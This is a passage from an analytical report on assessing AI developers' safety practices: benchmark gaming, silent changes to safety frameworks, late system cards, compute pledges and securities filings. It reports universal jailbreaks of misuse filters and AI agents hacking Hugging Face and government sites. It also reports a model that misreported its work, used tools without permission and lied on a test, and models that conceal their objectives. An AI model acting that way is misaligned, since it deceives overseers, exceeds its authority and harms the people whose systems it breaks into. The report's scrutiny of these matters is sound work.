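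The two sides got such different answers because the gain from choosing the best of several versions depends on how much their scores vary. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. To gain 100 points, a company would therefore need versions whose scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points. The scores of identical models differ only through luck in the voting, and if luck moves a score by about 5 points, the best of ten gains only about 8.

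So the gain could be large only if the versions really differed. Part of the gain is then genuine, because the company has found a version that people like more. Users benefit if the company releases that version and if voters like what users need.

*Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a repost of an article from The Verge, reports that Meta entered an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, which it had optimised for conversation. LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made this clearer. A Meta spokesperson said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants".

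LMArena's main defence was that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so companies can't just report their highest test score. The software developer Simon Willison replied that a company can still enter dozens of models, release the one that scores highest and withdraw the rest without their scores becoming public. According to The Decoder, LMArena said that it tries to meet every company's request for testing and that it was reviewing some of the paper's recommendations.

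A developer usually has several near-final versions of a model to test for safety. Testing them all and releasing the safest is good practice, but publishing the safest version's results and releasing a different version would be deceptive. If the versions hardly differ, the best result is mostly luck. The developer should therefore state in the system card how many versions it tested and whether the results come from the one it released.

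### How often developers announce changes to their frameworks

A reader who knows a company's safety framework well may not notice when the company rewrites it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of each rewrite a reader could learn about from the company's own account, such as a changelog or a blog post. Twelve developers published a framework after the Seoul summit, and Zhu collected every retrievable public version. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions, from which Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions.

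A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however loosely. For each revision, the study followed these steps:

1. Find each commitment from the old version in the new one, and list any commitments that are new.
2. Decide whether the commitment changed materially. A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer will publish or what happens as a result.
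3. Record whether the change strengthened or weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.
4. Read only the developer's account of the revision, and decide whether a reader would learn about the change.

The change is *announced* if the account would tell a reader that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is *partially announced* if the account mentions the commitment, or the kind of commitment, without the direction or substance. It is *silent* if the account does neither. The study then calculates two rates:

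strict silent rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient silent rate = silent / all material changes

Developers published an account for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64% (252/392). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30% (118/392).

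| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

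xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so they have no rate, and the averages leave out the company that explained least. Counting all of xAI's changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set a danger threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to make AI progress accelerate substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 removed "can or", leaving "has been used", and replaced the 2x example and the dates with "from historical rates". DeepMind's announcement said only that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

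The study codes this as a weakening, mainly because the number is gone, though DeepMind could reply that "e.g. 2x" was only an example and that it had no reliable way to measure a doubling. DeepMind also removed the fixed years, so nobody can say exactly which rate of progress to compare with. It dropped the word "can" as well, so a model's ability is no longer enough to cross the threshold, and someone has to have used it that way first. The announcement did mention the definitions, so the change counts as partially announced, which makes it silent only on the strict reading.

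### Whether the changes weakened the frameworks

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If all of these counted as strengthenings, the share would fall to 48% of all material changes. Most of the promises that developers altered became weaker, but the frameworks as a whole did not necessarily shrink. Zhu also coded changes that partly strengthened and partly weakened a commitment as weakenings. Excluding these lowers the 75% to 70%.

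On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, at 33% against 30%. Developers therefore mentioned the general area of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but they were less likely to make clear what had become weaker than what had become stronger.

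The lack of a clear announcement is only weak evidence that a change is a weakening. Weakenings are about 1.3 times as likely as strengthenings to lack one. Among changes to existing commitments, 82% of those not clearly announced were weakenings, but so were 69% of those clearly announced. A reader who wants to know what a developer has loosened has to compare the two versions rather than rely on the changelog.

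The people who write a changelog may omit changes unintentionally, because they describe a revision by theme, as they remember it, and overlook individual clauses. Zhu notes that this would explain why so much goes unmentioned, but not why weakenings go unmentioned more often. That pattern fits a sociological theory that organisations display the rules outsiders like to see and say less about the rest. Zhu still draws no conclusion about motives, since the writers may just be proud of what they added.

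The study's coding also has limits. Zhu was the only human coder. The others were versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Two of these models checked a sample of 50 items and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. But their agreement on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent was below the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions.

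The lenient rate is especially sensitive to such judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed items, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Grouping the changes by section of the document, and counting a section as announced if any change in it was announced, lowers the strict rate to 49%. Nobody has made a similar count for safety standards in other industries, so 64% may be normal.

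Eight revisions are too few to show what makes a good account of changes. Among these eight, longer accounts weren't much better, but those that listed more separate items tended to leave less out. The best form was a *redline*, a copy of the document with every edit marked. The study traced only one redlined revision, Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline showed all five material changes, while the accompanying prose left two of them unclear.

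California and the EU already require developers to explain revisions, but a general explanation can satisfy both requirements. Zhu proposes that developers should also have to list each material change and its direction. With only a redline, readers could miss an important change among dozens of trivial ones, and they would still have to work out its direction.

Developers sometimes change a framework without giving it a new version number. The study found nine files that developers had replaced this way. Most of the edits were harmless, such as corrected spelling. In March 2025, however, Meta deleted the words "match or" from the statement of what its framework covers, so the framework no longer covered models that only equal the most advanced ones.

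### Anthropic's version 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. This was the largest revision in the study and one of the most controversial. Of its 86 material changes, 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 added one.

In version 2.2, Anthropic said it would monitor a model's capabilities during training. If they became dangerous enough to require the company's stricter security standard, it would pause training until that standard was in place. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

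Anthropic announced this change and explained that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that were difficult but achievable, and that the whole industry would have to address some risks together. The argument has some force, since a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. But outsiders can no longer easily predict when Anthropic would stop, because they would need to know how far ahead it is, and Anthropic judges that itself.

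The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and one of its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". If all four companies make their caution depend on what their rivals do, each can cite the others as a reason to continue.

Anthropic was less open about other parts of the revision. Its account ran to more than 14,000 words but omitted 58 of the 86 changes on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. The company didn't mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had loosened its commitments on security audits and moved them to a separate compliance document. Anthropic published redlines for five other revisions of the policy, but not for this one.

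An earlier change was harder to spot. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pause if its models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In version 2.0, in October 2024, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" when it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Anyone who followed only the company's announcements would have thought the first big retreat came in 2026.

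Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance document from the website that hosts it. The current version has an itemised changelog, which is more than the law requires, but readers can't check the changelog without the earlier versions.

### Unflattering facts that developers published anyway

Developers sometimes say plainly that they have weakened their safety frameworks. In the changelog for its 2026 framework, Meta wrote that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI disclosed in the changelog for version 2 of its framework that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI published that version in April 2025, months before California's law took effect.

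Some companies have also published evidence that their safeguards failed. Anthropic and OpenAI let government testers in the United States and Britain examine non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found several ways around the filters, including *universal jailbreaks*, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies described this work publicly in 2025, although no law required them to.

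The companies had already strengthened the filters using the findings, so publishing them was less embarrassing than admitting to an unfixed weakness. But the disclosure is still fairly good evidence of care, because a careless company would have had little reason to let the testers in, and outsiders might never have learned what the testers found.

Low-scoring companies publish unwelcome results too. The Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba Cloud a D− but credited it with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

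Reports of dangerous capabilities are harder to interpret. Before releasing Mythos, Anthropic published detailed results showing a large jump in the model's hacking ability. Governments and other companies could use the warning to prepare, but the results also showed customers how powerful the model was.

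## Launch dates, late safety reports and withheld models

Outsiders have to take a developer's word for much of a system card, but they can check when the model went on sale and when the card appeared. These dates are evidence of whether the safety work kept up with the launch.

### Three measures of a launch

The *reporting lag* is the number of days between a model's public release and the publication of its safety report. During that time, people use the model without knowing what the developer found in testing. A long lag may mean that the developer released the model before it finished testing, or only that the report took longer to write.

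*Outside testing time* is the number of days testers from outside the company had with the final model before launch. Time with an earlier version counts for less, because later training can add flaws as well as remove them.

*Missing items* are things the law or the developer's own framework requires in the report but readers can't find there. A reader should list the required items before opening the report, so that its contents don't influence the list. Counting missing items favours developers with vague frameworks, because they promised less, so the count is better for holding a company to its own promises than for ranking it against rivals.

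### Late and missing reports

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a report with each major new model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quoted a spokesperson who said that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Google first gave that answer on 2 April and still had not published the card a week later. OpenAI had also sold Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, for weeks before publishing its card.

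In April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. One tester had had six months with GPT-4, while some testers of a newer model, o3, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Automation can speed up a fixed set of tests, but it may not replace months of people looking for dangers nobody had thought to test for.

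The next dispute was about whether a model was new. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for fresh evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, asked about these evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that further tests it had run confirmed the update was safe to launch.

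A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The score alone doesn't prove this, since longer reasoning can also raise scores. If Gallagher is right, customers used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to the previous model's evaluations.

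| Model | Available to customers | Safety report | Reporting lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | Early February 2025 | Late February 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Late March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Early February 2026 | Same day | 0 days |
| Deep Think update (Google) | 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro's card, a week later | 7 days if it was a new model |
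| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026, for selected organisations | Same day | 0 days |

Now that California requires large developers to publish a safety report by the day they release a model, an on-time report is weaker evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of careful developers and 50% of careless ones published on time before the law. Careful developers were then 1.8 times as likely as careless ones to be on time. If the law raises those shares to 99% and 90%, they are only 1.1 times as likely. A late report becomes stronger evidence of carelessness, because careless developers go from being five times as likely as careful ones to publish late to ten times as likely.

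A report published on time may still be unfinished. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September, the day of the launch. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) recorded in the system card's change log that it had corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had run the original evaluations with the wrong settings. It also recorded that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, and added Astra's results on the new versions. Correcting errors openly is good practice, but anyone measuring the lag should save a copy of the card on launch day and compare it with later versions.

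### How long outside testers had

Developers seldom publish the dates on which outside testers started and stopped. In the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI instead reported that expert testers spent 3,526 hours attacking safeguards against misuse for hacking, particularly the filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers. But these testers used earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2-thinking in December 2025 and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex in January. OpenAI thought a newer model would probably not change the results much.

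The testers found six complete universal jailbreaks. OpenAI said it would fix them but decided that they did not need to block the launch, because the filter was only one of several layers of protection. The British government's AI Security Institute had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex itself. In about ten hours of manual work, its testers built a jailbreak that succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

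A reader who saw only the total of 3,526 hours might think outsiders had examined the finished product for months. The British testers' ten hours are a better measure of outside testing time, though even ten hours was enough to find a serious weakness. It would also help to know how many days passed between the testers' last report and the launch, since a developer can't fix a flaw it learns about the night before.

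### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex also led to the first prominent accusation that a company had broken California's AI safety law. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as reaching the High danger level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project alleged that one required set was missing, the safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. If the framework required them, leaving them out also broke the law.

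OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work alone for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests and internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the launch.

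OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Despite that uncertainty, it exempted the model from the safeguards for autonomy. It also had no definitive evidence that the model reached High for cybersecurity, but there it treated the model as High. A careful company might have had good reasons for treating the two differently, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because the autonomy exemption let it launch without further work.

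Anthropic has described the same temptation. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original safety policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. A finding that a model lacks some ability still deserves the closest scrutiny when the opposite finding would have delayed a launch.

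OpenAI had some protection in place, as it had monitored for five months how staff used its coding models. It took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to misbehave. But the monitoring checked the model's actions only afterwards, so OpenAI conceded that the monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet the standard for a formal safeguards report. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented these safeguards. The incident makes the February decision look worse, though it doesn't show what the framework's wording required.

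A numerical limit is harder to reinterpret. In August 2025 xAI adopted a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. California's law had not yet taken effect. Still, anyone could see that the score was over the limit, so the only dispute was whether the limit applied.

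### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a wider accusation in September. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The document covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI sorts models into risk tiers from 1 to 3. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for its GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

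OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's official framework under California's law, so an assessment under a different document may not be enough.

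Each of the three releases is missing four tiers by a simple count, but some gaps matter more than others. For cyberattacks, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the highest level of the Preparedness Framework. The description of that level closely matches tier 3 in the newer document, so a reader can infer the missing tier. For harmful manipulation, the newer document calls the approach exploratory and defines no tiers, so OpenAI had none to assign.

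The serious gap is loss of control, which the Midas Project pointed out the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess, so a reader can't work out the tier from another rating. Some of the alignment evaluations in Astra's card bear on the same danger, but these individual tests don't amount to a judgement of the overall risk. OpenAI's agents had also recently gone beyond their instructions in several incidents.

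Whether the gap broke the law is less clear. OpenAI's promise to estimate risks using tiers applied only "where appropriate and practicable", and it described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But in the same document, it wrote without qualification that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control. It also wrote that it publishes details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting" when a model launches. A reader could reasonably expect at least a summary of the estimate. OpenAI either kept it private or never made one, and both count against the company.

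Anthropic also has two frameworks, and Gallagher describes its compliance document as much thinner than its voluntary policy. Both companies can therefore show the public a detailed policy while being legally bound by a different one. When a company cites its framework, readers should check which document it means.

### What California did

In February the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the first allegation. In August it opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and continued to monitor the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice.

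California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

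The state still has to prove these claims. The announcement of the suit concerns cybersecurity incidents, so it doesn't settle whether the missing risk tiers broke the law. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages and test records. Unlike measures based on public dates, those could show whether staff asked for more time before a launch and what managers told them.

### Why page counts mislead

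Journalists and researchers sometimes criticise safety reports for being short. A two-page report on a powerful model probably omits something important, but a long one may omit it too. The introduction to the GPT-5.3-Codex card includes a promise of the associated safeguards, and Gallagher found the note about ambiguous wording on page 29.

A card can also get longer without giving readers more information about the model. In September OpenAI lengthened Astra's card with appendices on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on a set of always-on agents called dots, but these did nothing to fill the gap on loss of control. Developers can add pages with almost no effort, especially now that AI can write them. Counting missing items takes longer than counting pages, but a developer can't improve its score by adding unrelated material.

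### Models that developers held back

If a rushed launch counts against a developer, a delayed or cancelled one should count in its favour, though the same questions about cost and other explanations apply. Developers announced several delays or cancellations in the second half of 2026.

| Decision | Length | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra (7 August) | Launched 27 days later | The launch date, but not the original plan |
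| OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models (late September) | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | Very little |
| OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Permanent | That customers never got the model |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model (30 November) | At least six weeks | Very little |

OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. Two days later it launched Astra with the strongest hacking abilities restricted. OpenAI used the extra time to settle whether the model was that dangerous, as a careful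 developer would.

OpenAI took a bigger step when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, gives two reasons from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

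The commercial cost was probably moderate. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two smaller models the week before the decision. It still had new products to sell, and by mid-November the research group Epoch AI was comparing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's best model. OpenAI therefore lost some weeks of sales of a better model and whatever it had spent preparing the launch.

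A careless company might also have halted the rollout, because an agent that misreports its work is a bad product and customers would have complained. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Nobody would debate whether a carmaker should sell such a car. The publicity was also useful to OpenAI. The news came a day before AI executives were due at the White House, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), and soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation.

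Even so, the decision is some evidence of care. A careless company could have patched the worst behaviour and launched on time, and outsiders might not have known that the model was less honest than the last one. Baronchelli noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders also could not tell whether OpenAI kept using it internally. OpenAI could have answered both questions by publishing the failed test results and its rules for internal use.

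Anthropic delayed an earlier stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company would not begin pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model until January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

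The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's other research and its rivals' work continued. The estimate measures the delay's effect on the world, not on Anthropic, since a company could lose a valuable lead in six weeks even if the industry barely slowed.

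Outsiders can't easily estimate what the delay cost Anthropic, or see when a training run starts. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it could use the idle chips to serve paying customers, and the delay would cost it little. Its staff and perhaps its cloud suppliers could confirm the delay, and an outside auditor with access to computing records could do so publicly. The pause in general releases is easier to check because releases are public, but Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough.

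### What else moves a launch date

Governments changed the timing of several launches in 2026. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), from the legal publication Lawfare, describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Counting these restrictions as voluntary restraint would give both companies too much credit. The government may also ask to see a model up to 30 days before release, so a month between finishing a model and releasing it may reflect a government review more than the developer's caution.

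Rivals also influence launch timing. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating within hours of each other, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). OpenAI released Astra two days later. It had been doing extra tests for more than three weeks, so although the timing looks like a race, OpenAI may have chosen a competitive moment to announce a finished product. A launch soon after a rival's is better evidence of haste if the developer also skipped a test or brought the date forward.

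A developer short of computing power may also limit a launch and give safety as the reason. One sign of this would be that it opened access as soon as new data centres came online, without changing its safeguards.

Launches have also become hard to date. On 3 September, only selected organisations could use GPT-6 Astra. ChatGPT subscribers and software developers were to get access in the "coming days", and only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A company could make its reporting lag look shorter by calling the first weeks of sales a preview and counting from the general release.

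Outsiders can prevent this by counting from the first day any outside customer could use the model. But a slow release can be good practice, because the developer can find problems while few people are exposed to them. Outsiders should therefore also record the date of each wider release. If the developer discloses when staff began to use the model, they should record that date too, because a report published on launch day comes too late to warn anyone about the risks of internal use.

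## Spending, staffing and lobbying as evidence

Outsiders can often see when a developer launched a model, but not how much money, computing power and staff time it spent on making the model safe. Those amounts are useful evidence because resources spent on safety can't also go to other work, such as training the next model.

Computing power, or *compute*, is probably the best resource to follow. Developers never have enough of it, so they have to choose which projects go without. Its use also leaves records, such as usage logs and electricity bills. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

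The figures are hard to interpret, partly because there is no agreed definition of safety spending. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define capabilities work for a possible limit on research that makes models more capable. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Their own definition makes an exception for narrow safety research but counts doubtful cases as capabilities, whereas a company that wants to look careful has a reason to count them as safety.

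Some projects also serve both purposes. OpenAI's plan for making very advanced AI safe was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and such a system could probably do other AI research too.

Compute figures are also harder to interpret when a company is growing. Suppose safety research gets 10 of a company's 100 units of compute one year and 18 of 300 the next. The company could announce an 80% increase and a critic could complain that safety's share fell from 10% to 6%, and both would be right. The total limits how many experiments the researchers can run, while the share is a better guide to the company's priorities.

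### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote to the problem 20% of the compute it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, tweeted that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

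OpenAI closed the team ten months later, after both leaders resigned, and reassigned its roughly 25 members. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never got close to 20%, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a later web summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the real allocation at 1% to 2%, often on the oldest hardware.

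OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes. They wanted to emphasize testing models under development over theorizing about future ones. That could be a good reason to move chips away from the team, but it doesn't explain what happened to the 20%.

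The promise's wording makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. The table shows how much these readings differ, assuming that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 supplied all its compute in the first year and that its total compute then doubled every year.

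| Reading of the promise | Share of all compute in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

On the last reading, an allocation of 1% to 2% in the first year was on schedule, and the four years don't end until July 2027. OpenAI also gave no figure for the compute it had secured. It promised the 20% to the problem rather than to the team, and expected "many teams to contribute", so it could count chips that other teams used.

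The refused requests are weak evidence of carelessness, because teams at AI companies want more chips than they get. The sources had also worked on the project or close to it, and may have resented its closure. There is stronger evidence in OpenAI's making such a prominent promise without telling the team how to calculate its budget. OpenAI could have made the promise checkable by stating the base in chip-hours, a minimum for each year and which teams counted.

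### Measurements instead of promises

Anthropic has since published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI took about 12%. The company discussed reserving compute for safety as one possible way to pace AI development. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also said it planned to give outside evaluators enough internal access to monitor such figures.

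This 6% can't be compared with OpenAI's 20%. OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by 2023, spread over four years, while Anthropic measured a share of one week's research. A big training run that week would have lowered the figure. Anthropic also chose the week and decided what counted as safety. Still, the disclosure is mild evidence of care, because Anthropic had no legal duty to publish a figure that critics could easily call small.

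Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard report every two weeks, which an outside auditor would verify. Their example company divides its compute like this:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
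| Filters that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all the "other research" is safety work, this company could truthfully say that safety gets 4% of its compute, 6% of its research compute, or 8% of its compute if it counts the filters as safety. A reader therefore needs to know what the company counted as safety and which total it divided by.

### Anthropic's securities filing

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must give the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue if it misstates or omits a material fact.

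*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1 describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in a filing by SpaceX. The risks range from losing key staff to models that "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and of an accident so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

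Liability encourages long lists like this because leaving out a warning could lead to a lawsuit, while including an unnecessary one does the company little harm. Lawyers for a careless developer would therefore insist on nearly the same warnings, so a sentence about what AI "could" do has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Statements about what has already happened are more useful. According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". It also wrote that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. A company selling shares has little reason to exaggerate these problems.

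The filing can also be compared with what Anthropic has said and done voluntarily:

| Subject | Securities filing | Voluntary statement or act |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's internal work | Writes "a large and growing share" of the code | August 2026 risk report: wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products |
| Danger from that work | Misaligned models "could undermine" research and add vulnerabilities | February 2026 risk report: risk from automated research "very low" |
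| Slowing down | Only together with the industry, on Mowshowitz's reading | November 2026: delayed training its next model alone |
| Compute | Plans to spend up to $567 billion | September 2026: about 6% of research compute went to safety in one week |

The voluntary report is more precise about Claude's internal work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the August report described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

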